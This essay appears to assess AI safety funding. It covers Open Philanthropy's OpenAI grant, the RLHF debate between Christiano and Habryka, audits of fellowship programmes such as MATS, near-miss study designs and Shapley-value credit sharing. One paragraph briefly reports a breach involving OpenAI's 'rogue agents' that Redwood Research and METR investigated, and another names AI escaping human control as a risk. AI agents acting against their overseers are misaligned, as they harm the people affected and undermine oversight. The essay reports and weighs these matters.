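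One critic compared ambitious AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, another 30 would raise its chance of at least one breakthrough from 63% to 73%. If it could already afford 500, another 30 would add only 0.2 percentage points. Moskovitz's defence therefore depends on how easily OpenAI could have raised more money. Although a pledge is less useful than money already received, he is probably right that OpenAI had other options, because its first backers had talked of providing up to $1 billion.

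Outsiders know even less about what the board seat achieved. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the leadership to spend time on them. According to a second-hand account, an Open Philanthropy researcher believed the seat had led to good changes but could not describe them because of a confidentiality agreement. That may be true, but it means the public can see OpenAI's growth and not the benefits that are supposed to outweigh it.

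### The decision and its result

Critics often cite Altman's return as proof that the grant bought little influence. A defender replied that, for a few days, prediction markets showed a substantial chance that he would stay out. If he had, many of the same critics would probably now call the grant a triumph. The quality of a decision made in 2017 cannot depend on whether OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in 2023. Another defender thought $30 million was still a reasonable price for a board seat at the future leading AI company, and that the mistake came later, when safety-minded directors failed to keep their seats.

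Open Philanthropy's decision to fund OpenAI should be judged by what the funder could have known in 2017. It correctly expected OpenAI to become extremely important, and it had few other ways to influence a leading AI developer. But one director can't outvote the rest of a board, and it was already clear that organisations rarely turn down very large profits.

The advice behind the grant was also less independent than it should have been. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates for a partnership. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. They also shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. To its credit, Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this on the grant's public page, but disclosure did not make the advice more independent.

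The grant still looks defensible as a gamble. Its main weakness was that the funder published no criteria for deciding whether the partnership was doing harm.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

OpenAI took up alignment research, as Karnofsky had hoped. The best-known result was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People pick which of a model's answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the first model is then trained to give answers the second scores highly. Christiano had written about the idea since 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, so Karnofsky's presence may have made little difference to it.

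OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. By any measure of adoption, RLHF was one of the most successful pieces of safety research ever, but some people in the field think it did more harm than good.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work, first for its value to later research. He argued that people have to get simple methods working before they can study how those methods fail, and that more ambitious proposals use the same parts. One such proposal has two AI systems debate each other while a human judges. He found it a fairly compelling objection that researchers could have waited, because most of the follow-up methods did not work well until models became much larger. He had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100.

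His next premise was that RLHF had little effect on profits, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available for over two years without causing nearly as much excitement. Christiano replied that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse directly with users and had made it much easier to try. He added that most people had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3.

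Two comparisons bear on this disagreement, but neither clearly isolates the effect of RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen tests in which text-davinci-003 did only modestly better, but OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft released in Bing in early 2023, apparently without RLHF. It behaved so erratically that he considered it commercially unviable, but another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Average scores on ordinary questions may also miss how a chatbot behaves when users try to provoke it, which is what matters most to a company. Habryka's argument seems stronger on that point.

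The two men then tried to estimate the damage. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, out of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size, 2 to 5%. He estimated that the whole ChatGPT release had brought forward AI as capable as humans by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards building such systems. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had caused a speed-up of a few tenths of a percent, or a few days. Both men are well informed, but these are guesses, and there is no data that could settle them.

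Christiano also argued that someone would have developed RLHF anyway. A critic replied that the work was then neutral at best, since its benefits would have arrived anyway too. The critic added that if nobody else would have developed RLHF, the commercial damage made the work harmful. Christiano rejected both arguments, writing that most research mainly makes things happen sooner, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits before anyone can call the work harmful overall.

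His logic is right, but his reply doesn't show whether the net effect was good or bad. If the work brought RLHF forward by a year, it brought forward both the safety benefits and the commercial effects. He makes a better argument about timing, which is that safety researchers developed the method before it was commercially important, and companies would have developed it themselves once it was. The early start would then have helped research more than sales. Habryka doubted that companies would have developed it themselves, because the other teams that used RLHF had close ties to the same group of people. Their work was weak evidence that unconnected researchers would have done it.

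Christiano's last main premise was that holding back would have gained less time than it seems to, because people would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested faster and more abruptly when they noticed what it could do. He also thought that most useful safety work happens once researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. A critic answered that it would be better to reach that point and then agree not to rush. That would be better, but whether it was possible is a political question that can't be settled with data on RLHF.

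Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, makes a more general objection in *ASI existential risk*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Nielsen thinks the fundamental danger is the power it would give to anyone, for instance to design a virus, whether or not the AI itself stays under control. Alignment brings that power closer by making AI products acceptable to customers and governments, and it can't stop an army or a criminal group from training a less restrained version.

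If Nielsen is right, even alignment research that works perfectly could raise the overall risk, but if the main danger is that AI systems escape human control, the same research could be essential. A funder can't tell which is true by counting how many companies use RLHF.

### The claim that safety work started the race

Some critics extend the charge from one method to the whole early field, arguing that people who feared a race between AI companies did a great deal to start one. In their account, people worried about AI risk introduced DeepMind's founders to an early investor. OpenAI was founded partly out of distrust of DeepMind. Anthropic was founded out of distrust of OpenAI, and its first money came from investors who cared about safety. Future founders of Anthropic also led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI and published research showing that language models improve reliably with more data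 and computing power. Google's leaders hesitated to spend heavily on such models until ChatGPT alarmed them.

The usual answer is that the technology was coming anyway. Christiano pointed out that Google researchers working on language, not alignment, invented the transformer, the design behind today's models. Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training models to predict text, which led to the GPT series, also had nothing to do with alignment. Both are strong evidence that somebody would have built large language models, but weaker evidence about when, and critics such as Habryka care about the timing.

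Christiano also defended some of the acceleration. He argued that if AI had developed more slowly, companies would later have had far more computing power and could have scaled up their models much more suddenly. In hindsight, he guessed that avoiding this was worth more than all the extra direct work the safety community would have done if AI had moved more slowly over the preceding five years. Critics replied that buying chips early also encourages manufacturers to make more of them, and that a reckless company could use the same excuse.

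The claim that early AI safety work started the race will probably stay unresolved, because nobody can rerun the 2010s without AI safety researchers. It also matters less for new grants than it may seem to. Even if it is true, the race is now under way, and a grant made in 2026 can only affect what happens next.

### The funders' view and their financial ties

Coefficient Giving's Berger told Smith that its early AI bets "have aged really well". The Hugging Face breach prompted much of this praise, but the agents involved belonged to OpenAI, which Coefficient Giving funded in 2017. Redwood Research, which it funds now, helped to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR, a group that tests AI models, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Supporters can count the investigation as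 a success, while critics can count the breach as a harm that came from backing OpenAI.

Some of the people who have to choose between those readings have financial or family ties to AI companies. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. The same article disclosed that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

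Much of the next wave of funding would come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. TNW warned that independent scrutiny of AI companies will then depend on those companies' valuations. If the shares fell, the budget for scrutiny would shrink, perhaps when companies under financial pressure were cutting corners.

A donor who grows richer as AI companies grow has a reason to see a grant that helped those companies as a success. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Such financial ties do not show that anyone has misjudged a grant, but they matter more here than in a dispute about how many people a course trained, because the evidence is more open to interpretation. That is one reason to want reviewers from outside the funder.

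### Naming signs of harm before paying

A funder can at least write down, before it pays, which observations would count as harm. For the OpenAI grant, these might have included a decision to give outside investors a claim on profits, a fall in the share of computing power going to safety research, or a chief executive whom the board could not remove. A director could have noticed any of these fairly easily.

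A result is evidence of harm only if it is more likely when the grant is harmful than when it is helpful. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that a grant is doing harm, then sees a result that is three times as likely if the grant is harmful as if it is helpful. The funder should raise that estimate to 56% (0.9 / 1.6). Rapid growth at OpenAI would have been poor evidence that Open Philanthropy's grant was harmful, because the case for the grant assumed that OpenAI would become very influential.

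A funder can identify the most disputed premise behind a research grant and ask what would count against it. During the argument over RLHF, Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more imitation training and no RLHF, Sydney's failures would stay much worse than ChatGPT's. That result would have undermined Christiano's claim that RLHF mattered little commercially, without the need to wait for a catastrophe.

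Nielsen proposes testing whether a grant's work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. A funder could apply this test to almost any grant. The OpenAI grant would have failed it on the day it was made. The Redwood grant is harder to classify, since Redwood's staff help OpenAI but build their expertise outside the company. A funder who thinks loss of control is the main danger might reject the test, because such a funder wants to pay for making the leading companies' systems safer. That funder should record its view of the danger before the results come in, so that it can't quietly adopt a more convenient one later.

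The funder also needs to decide what it will do if the signs appear. Open Philanthropy was paying OpenAI in yearly instalments, so it could have attached conditions to the second and third payments. The board seat posed a harder problem, because a director who resigns in protest also gives up their vote.

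## Comparison groups for training programmes

Training programmes are easier to judge than a board seat at OpenAI, because they turn away many people who resemble the ones they accept. The rejected applicants can serve as a comparison group, which gives a rough idea of what would have happened to the fellows without the programme. Most AI safety fellowships already have application scores and contact details for everyone they rejected.

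### What 17 programmes publish

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, ARENA, AI Safety Camp and the Horizon Fellowship. By the auditor's count, at least $70 million had gone into such programmes. The auditor used AI to search for what each programme published about its results, then checked every figure against the live page.

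| What the programme publishes | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group | 0 |
| Outcome measures that it chose before a cohort started | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to its headline figure | 2 |

Even an informal follow-up of rejected applicants would have counted in the first row, but the programmes that discussed the counterfactual had only asked participants what they thought would have happened if they had not taken part.

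The audit covered only published evidence, so the zero doesn't rule out unpublished evaluations. A MATS staff member replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS but never released them. The investigations may be very good, but other donors can't use them, and outsiders can't tell whether they include a comparison group.

Some of the published figures are hard to interpret. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, reports that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term or say how many graduates the percentage is based on. LASR Labs reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but only in recruitment posts. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

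The auditor concluded that the organisations with the most money disclosed the least. The MATS staff member thought the camp was more open simply because it had struggled to raise money and needed to persuade donors, while better-funded programmes did not. This explanation is plausible. If it is right, the funders are partly responsible for the weak disclosure, since they could have asked for better evidence before paying.

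### Selection effects at MATS

A selection effect is a difference between participants and other people that existed before the programme began. If MATS had closed the day after choosing its fellows, they would probably still have had better careers in AI safety than the applicants it rejected. A high placement rate reflects both this head start and whatever the fellowship added.

MATS, which publishes more about its results than most programmes, surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024 and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were working on AI alignment, either for an organisation or independently. People who have left the field have less reason to answer such a survey. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% (0.46 × 0.78), if none of the alumni who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

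A later survey, in 2025, received 123 replies, and in several cohorts every respondent worked at an AI safety organisation. MATS treats these answers as an upper bound on its impact, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

A programme can get all its participants to answer a survey while it is still paying them. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* describes a course that got a 100% response to an anonymous survey. Students had to confirm on a separate form that they had completed the survey before they could receive their stipend. A full response is harder to get two years later, when there is more to learn about participants' careers. Even a full response would only show what happened to participants, and the funder also needs to know what would have happened to them without the programme.

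In a MATS survey of alumni, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining the two answers makes the programme's effect hard to estimate. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" a 70% chance. MATS would then be responsible for about 16% of the publications if all of these alumni had answered "possibly", and about 55% if all had answered "probably". Alumni are also guessing what would have happened without MATS, and many are grateful to the programme, which may bias their answers.

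In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. To the auditor, this suggested that MATS may be crediting its training with results that come from its selection of participants, because people who would do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to enter the field on their own. That worry is reasonable, but alumni might also have been willing to work unpaid because MATS provides mentors, colleagues and an office that they could not get elsewhere. In the survey, 72% called mentorship either the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. The 30% figure is useful for setting stipends because it shows that those people didn't need one, but it doesn't show that they didn't need the fellowship.

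Asking participants what they might have done without the programme is more informative. When MATS asked this of scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% mentioned alignment research with a mentor, and 21% mentioned a job outside alignment at a technology company. Scholars could give more than one answer, so the share who thought they might have worked on alignment anyway was between 24% and 37%. The selection of people already likely to work on alignment therefore seems to explain a good part of MATS's placement rate, but probably not all of it.

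### Two tests for a job placement

Placing a fellow in a job adds to the field only if the fellow would not have got the job without the programme and the employer would not have filled the post equally well with someone else.

Suppose 80 of 100 fellows get jobs in AI safety, but 60 of them would have done so without the programme. The programme then caused 20 placements. If employers would otherwise have hired equally good candidates for 15 of those 20 posts, the programme added five people to the field. A funder who spent $2 million on the cohort could accurately report a cost of $25,000 per placement or $400,000 per person added to the field.

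None of the 17 programmes had published anything on the second test. Comparing alumni with rejected applicants can't help much with it, because the test concerns the employer's other options. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has come closest, by reporting 15 headhunting cases in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. A programme could go further by asking managers who hire its alumni who their second choice was and what they would have done if the alumnus had not applied. It could also check how long such posts usually stay vacant and how often employers have to readvertise them.

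The second test probably matters more now than a few years ago. One review of the field estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and found that the main shortages were of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If so, an employer with a junior research post will usually have several good candidates.

Counting filled posts can also miss some of a programme's value. Employers save time when a fellowship has already screened the candidates, and some fellows create new jobs. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey wrote that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". If that is right, MATS deserves some credit for everyone Apollo has hired, including people who were never fellows.

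### Regression discontinuity

The first test is easier to study, because people who narrowly missed a place are similar to people who narrowly won one. Regression discontinuity is a method for comparing them. It requires a score for each applicant, R, and a cutoff, c, above which the programme admits people. The researcher also chooses an outcome, Y, which could be 1 if the applicant works full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision and 0 otherwise. The effect of admission at the cutoff is:

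τ = lim(r↓c) E[Y | R = r] − lim(r↑c) E[Y | R = r]

The first term is the share of admitted applicants in safety jobs as their scores fall towards the cutoff. The second is the share of rejected applicants in those jobs as their scores rise towards it. If the programme makes a difference, the share jumps at the cutoff, and τ is the size of the jump.

To estimate the effect of admission, a researcher keeps the applicants whose scores lie within some distance of the cutoff, fits a line to the outcomes on each side, and measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 70 and the chance of getting a safety job is 1 percentage point higher for each extra point scored. Rejected applicants score 60 on average, and 30% of them get such jobs. Admitted applicants score 80 on average, and 65% do. The simple difference is 35 percentage points. But at the cutoff, the line for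 rejected applicants is at 40% and the line for admitted applicants is at 55%. The effect of admission is therefore 15 percentage points, and the other 20 come from admitted applicants' higher scores.

The method assumes that, without the programme, outcomes would have changed smoothly across the cutoff. This assumption fails if staff see the scores and then move their favourites above the cutoff. Researchers can check for this using measures the programme could not have affected, such as the number of papers applicants published before applying. If that number also jumps at the cutoff, the two groups were different from the start.

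Selection is noisy, which makes it easier to find a comparison group. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relationship with those ratings. Only admitted applicants were rated, so these results understate how well MATS can tell strong applicants from weak ones across the whole pool. Near the cutoff, though, the ranking of applicants is probably close to random, which fits other evidence that experts often misjudge junior researchers.

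Often the score doesn't fully decide who gets in, because some successful applicants decline and others come off a waiting list. Researchers then use a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity, which divides the jump in the outcome at the cutoff by the jump in the admission rate. If the share in safety jobs rises by 9 points and the share admitted rises by 60 points, the estimated effect of admission is 15 points (9 / 0.6).

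The choice of cutoff matters a lot. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 cohort. Language models scored their applications, and roughly the top 600 went forward to mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 on a waiting list.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the line at 600 would be nearly useless, although a cutoff based on a single numerical score usually suits this kind of comparison. MATS found that mentors almost never ranked the lowest scorers above the line, so those applicants had little more chance of a place than the ones just below it. If 2% of those just above the line got in, and a place raised the chance of a safety job by 20 percentage points, the difference between the two sides would be 0.4 percentage points, which is too small for a study of this size to detect.

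The more useful cutoff is in each mentor's list, between the last person who received an offer and the next person. A researcher could compare those two people across all the lists. If MATS kept the rankings, the same comparison would also work for earlier cohorts, in which each research group reviewed its own applicants without a common score.

### How many people a study needs

Small groups differ a lot by chance. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

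n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of fellows and near misses in safety jobs. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If 60% of fellows and 40% of near misses get safety jobs, each group needs 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 people. If the shares are 55% and 45%, each group needs about 390.

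Regression discontinuity needs more people than a simple comparison because it has to estimate how outcomes change with scores on each side of the cutoff, as well as the gap at the cutoff. If scores are spread evenly on each side, it needs about four times as many people, or 380 in each group to tell a rate of 60% from one of 40%.

A single MATS cohort could support the simple comparison but not the full method. With 120 people who received offers and 63 on the waiting list, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 21 points. Some of any difference it found would reflect selection, since many of the 120 were well above the cutoff. Smaller programmes would need years. LASR Labs, for example, takes 12 to 16 people at a time, so it would need about seven cohorts to reach 95 fellows.

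The auditor proposed pooling data from several programmes. That would give a usable sample, but it would average across quite different fellowships, so a good programme's results could mask a useless one's. A large funder could still learn whether this kind of spending works in general, which no one outside knows now.

A small study can also be harmful if people misread it. With 20 fellows and 20 near misses, a measured difference of 10 points would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −21 to +41. A donor might conclude that the programme doesn't work, although the result is compatible with a very large benefit.

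### Objections from people who run programmes

Some people who run these programmes think a regression discontinuity study would compare the wrong applicants. One person who selects participants for ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, expects the best three people in a group of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined. The study would compare the 15th applicant with the 16th, so it wouldn't measure the bootcamp's effect on the participants expected to achieve the most.

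The auditor replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference to people near the cutoff. That may be true of the chance of getting a job, but most of the value could still come from the best applicants. Suppose each of the top three produces 10 units of useful work, a tenth of it due to the bootcamp, while each of the other 12 produces half a unit, a third of it due to the bootcamp. The bootcamp then adds 3 units through the top three and 2 through the rest. An estimate at the cutoff is the right one for deciding whether to expand a cohort from 60 to 70 people. A funder deciding whether the programme should exist also needs detailed histories of its most successful alumni.

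At MATS, mentors choose the fellows. Mentors volunteer their time, and good ones are scarcer than good fellows. The staff member who answered the audit feared that mentors would leave if MATS assigned them fellows they had not picked. This is a serious objection to admitting fellows by lottery, but not to studying past applicants, since that would not change anyone's place.

Randomised admission would give the clearest answer, because only chance would separate the two groups. The lottery need not include the strongest applicants. MATS, for example, could fill 70 of 100 places as usual and draw the other 30 by lot from 60 people whom mentors considered equally good. Four such rounds would produce 120 people in each group. Some people find it unfair to let chance decide a career, but chance already plays a large part if the ranking near the cutoff is mostly noise. A programme could announce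 the lottery in advance and give those who lost a certificate saying they had qualified. Randomising would be harder for programmes that admit everyone above a fixed standard, as ML4Good sometimes does, because they may not have more qualified applicants than places.

Another common objection is urgency. The MATS staff member expects human-level AI within a few years and pointed out that the programme's most important results, such as new research organisations, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear. That delay is a real drawback for a new trial. But the people MATS rejected in 2023 and 2024 have already had that time, and many of their jobs and papers are public, so a researcher could look them up in weeks. The programme would need either the applicants' consent or a documented legal justification to use their applications this way, because they were submitted for admission, not research.

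MATS also says that its main aim is to speed up careers in AI safety, more than to bring in people who would never have joined. Evaluators who checked only once, three years later, might therefore find no difference even if MATS had worked as intended. They can avoid this by recording when each person starts working in AI safety. Suppose the gap between the percentages of fellows and near misses in safety jobs rises from zero to 30 points after six months, then falls to 20 after a year, 10 after 18 months and zero after two years. If it changes steadily between those dates, fellows have gained an average of 3.6 months of safety work each, which a funder can compare with the cost.

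Alumni gave fairly modest estimates of how much MATS sped up their work. In the 2024 survey, 10% said that it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. The effect on careers is probably larger than these figures suggest, because someone can start a job much sooner without publishing any sooner.

### Near misses in science funding

For years, researchers have studied science grants by looking at applicants who narrowly missed funding, and the results should make AI safety funders cautious about treating career success as evidence of better research. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch programme that gives recent PhD graduates grants of €250,000. Reviewers ranked the applicants, and the programme funded everyone above a strict cutoff. The researchers compared the lowest-ranked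 winners with the highest-ranked applicants who were turned down.

Among applicants who just won the early grant, 26% later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who just missed it. Winning also raised the chance of becoming a full professor from 19% to 28%. After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more in research funding, not counting the early grant. But Bol and colleagues could not detect any effect on research output, as measured by publications, citations or a combination of the two.

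A study of an AI safety fellowship that looked only at jobs could find a similar benefit. In MATS's 2025 survey, 30 respondents credited the programme with a stronger CV and 21 with a reference from their mentor, while 32 credited it with better research or technical skills. CVs and references help fellows beat other candidates, so they can raise the placement rate without adding anything to the field. Such a study should therefore also assess the quality of people's work, preferably with judges who don't know who was a fellow.

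The Dutch results also show that rejection itself has effects. Only 40% of the near misses applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. If the near misses had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at the same rate as before, about 15% would have won one instead of 10%. So roughly a third of the gap between the groups seems to come from near misses applying less often. A comparison with rejected applicants measures the difference between getting in and being turned down, and if rejection discourages people, that difference will overstate the programme's benefit.

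Rejection may also help a researcher's career. *Early-career setback and future career impact (2019)* compared researchers who narrowly missed or narrowly won grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The near misses later outperformed the winners by 21%, although they received an average of $0.29 million less from the NIH in the first five years. The funding gap disappeared in the next five years, whereas in the Netherlands it kept growing. If a setback drives some people out of research, those who stay may be stronger, so a fellowship study has to follow all applicants, not just those still in the field.

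Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, used all applications for the NIH's standard research grants from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Jacob and Lefgren think the effect is small because funders compete, so a good researcher who loses one grant can often find another. The result therefore does not mean that $1.7 million buys one paper.

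AI safety now has many fellowships, and someone who narrowly misses MATS may join LASR Labs instead. Comparing MATS fellows with applicants who narrowly missed could then show that MATS makes little difference, even if the fellowships together make a large one. That result would help a donor decide whether to give MATS more money, but it would be a bad reason to stop funding fellowships altogether. A study should therefore record which other programmes the rejected applicants joined.

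Comparing people before and after a programme is not enough to show that it worked. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russian medical researchers who won grants did not increase their output any more than rejected applicants did. After adding data from four other countries, the author found a small effect, but attributed it to already productive young scientists whose output would have kept growing without a grant.

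### AI Safety Camp and ML4Good

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small research teams with a mentor. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which followed 101 alumni of three online camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had at least one such publication afterwards, not counting work from the camp itself. The assessors then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, leaving eight whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

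The survey produced a much wider range, from 1.6% to 17%. Four of 24 respondents, or 17%, called the camp pivotal to their start in alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the people who did not reply, the share falls to 4 of 249, or 1.6%. Arb Research settled on 5 to 10%. A camp for 100 people costs $60,000 to $300,000, so each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. At 1.6%, the more expensive camp would cost almost $190,000 per new researcher.

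This estimate is more careful than most that programmes publish, and excluding experienced people removed an obvious selection effect. But without a comparison group, it still counts all eight researchers as results of the camp. People apply because they are already interested in AI safety, and some newcomers would have entered the field anyway. If three of 101 similar people would have started publishing without the camp, it produced only five additional researchers, and each one cost 60% more than estimated.

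Arb Research was also not fully independent, because two of its directors are alumni of the camp and one of them was among the respondents who called it pivotal. The report disclosed that both had attended and that they and the camp's organisers had commented on a draft. The lead investigator had expected to find almost nobody whose career the camp had changed, so the report is less likely to have deliberately flattered the camp.

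A near-miss study might not have been possible for the early camps. One former participant recalled that the 2018 camp accepted about 80% of applicants, which would leave few rejected applicants to compare with participants. For a programme that accepts most applicants, a funder might instead look at people who were accepted but could not attend, although they may differ from participants in things like how much free time they had.

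ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate, an attempt to allow for people who did not reply, a full cost per outcome and caveats about the method. ML4Good had chosen the outcome measures before surveying alumni, but not before running the bootcamps. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

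ML4Good has usually interviewed about 40 people for 20 places, so each bootcamp leaves about 20 people who were interviewed but not admitted. Comparing the two groups from one bootcamp could reliably detect only a difference of about 44 percentage points or more, but five bootcamps would provide roughly 100 people in each group. Paying the rejected applicants $50 each to answer a short survey, as one commenter on the audit suggested, would then cost about $5,000. ML4Good should publish its outcome measures and planned analysis before anyone sees the data.

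## Dividing credit among several funders

Even a perfect comparison group would show only what a programme as a whole added, and a programme usually has several funders. Each wants to know what its own money achieved, which could mean the programme's total result, the difference its own grant made, or its fair share of the credit. People often confuse these quantities because they are the same when a programme has one funder and would have failed without it.

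Suppose a research project needs three grants of equal size. It produces 300 units of value if it gets all three and nothing if it gets fewer. Three funders each make one grant, so the project produces 300 units. The difference one funder made is the result with its grant minus the result without it, or 300 − 0 = 300. All three funders can truthfully claim this, so the same value is counted more than once and their claims add up to 900. A fair share would be 100 each.

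Suppose a fourth funder also offers a grant, and any three grants are enough. If one funder drops out, the project goes ahead anyway, so each funder makes a difference of zero. Their claims add up to zero, although the project still produces 300. Dividing each funder's difference by the number of funders gives the right total in the first case but not in this one. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each invented. The world would have had calculus without one of them, but it would be strange to conclude that neither deserves any credit.

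### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule in the 1950s for dividing what a group achieves together. The share of funder i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of funders, S is a group of funders that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is what it could achieve on its own. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the funders in S come before funder i if the funders arrive in a random order. The second bracket is what funder i adds by joining S.

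A funder's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all possible orders of arrival. In the example with three funders, the first two to arrive add nothing and the last adds 300. Each funder comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 100. With four funders, the third to arrive adds 300 and the others add nothing. Each funder comes third in a quarter of the orders, so each gets 75.

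| | Three funders, all necessary | Four funders, any three enough |
|---|---|---|
| Total result | 300 | 300 |
| Difference each funder made | 300 | 0 |
| Sum of those differences | 900 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each funder | 100 | 75 |

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total; funders who add the same amount to every group of other funders get the same share; a funder who never adds anything gets nothing; and a funder's share of two separate projects combined is the sum of its shares of each.

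Sempere also likes the Shapley value because nobody can gain credit by waiting. If a government builds vaccination clinics and a charity later reminds parents to use them, the charity seems responsible for all the extra vaccinations. If the charity is ready first and the government then builds the clinics, the government seems responsible instead. Each one's Shapley value is the same in either order, so a funder gains no extra credit by holding back until a project is one grant short and then claiming to have saved it.

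However, the rule bases shares on what each group of funders could have done, regardless of who actually paid. If three of the four funders pay and the fourth keeps its money, the fourth still gets 75. Sempere gives a similar case, in which a charity spends $1 million on bed nets and a government department would have spent $500,000 on them otherwise. Even if the department had no other use for its money, its Shapley value is $250,000 worth of nets, although it bought none. That may be reasonable in a negotiation over who should pay, but few people would call it credit.

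### Displaced funding

When the other three funders pay for the project, the fourth funder's money becomes displaced funding, which is money that a funder would have given to a project but now spends elsewhere.

Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a fellowship, and another funder responds by withdrawing $60,000 that it had planned to give. The fellowship has only $40,000 more than it would have had. The other $60,000 goes to whatever the second funder does next. If r is the value of a dollar spent there, compared with a dollar spent on the fellowship, the donor's gift is worth:

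$40,000 + $60,000 × r

If the next project is as good as the fellowship (r = 1), the gift is worth the full $100,000. If it is half as good, the gift is worth $70,000, and if it is useless, $40,000. If the next project does as much harm per dollar as the fellowship does good (r = −1), the gift does more harm than good, even though the fellowship succeeds.

In *The fungibility question* (2024), GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, compares two places where a charity gives children medicine to prevent malaria. GiveWell estimates that if it did not fund the programme, there would be a 20% chance in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay instead. It also estimates that other uses of money from the Global Fund, one of those funders, are about 14% as valuable as this programme. If the same is true of the other funder,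 $100 is worth $82.80 in Sokoto (80 + 20 × 0.14) and $44.10 in Togo (35 + 65 × 0.14). Displaced funding alone would therefore make a grant to Togo worth about half as much as the same grant to Sokoto.

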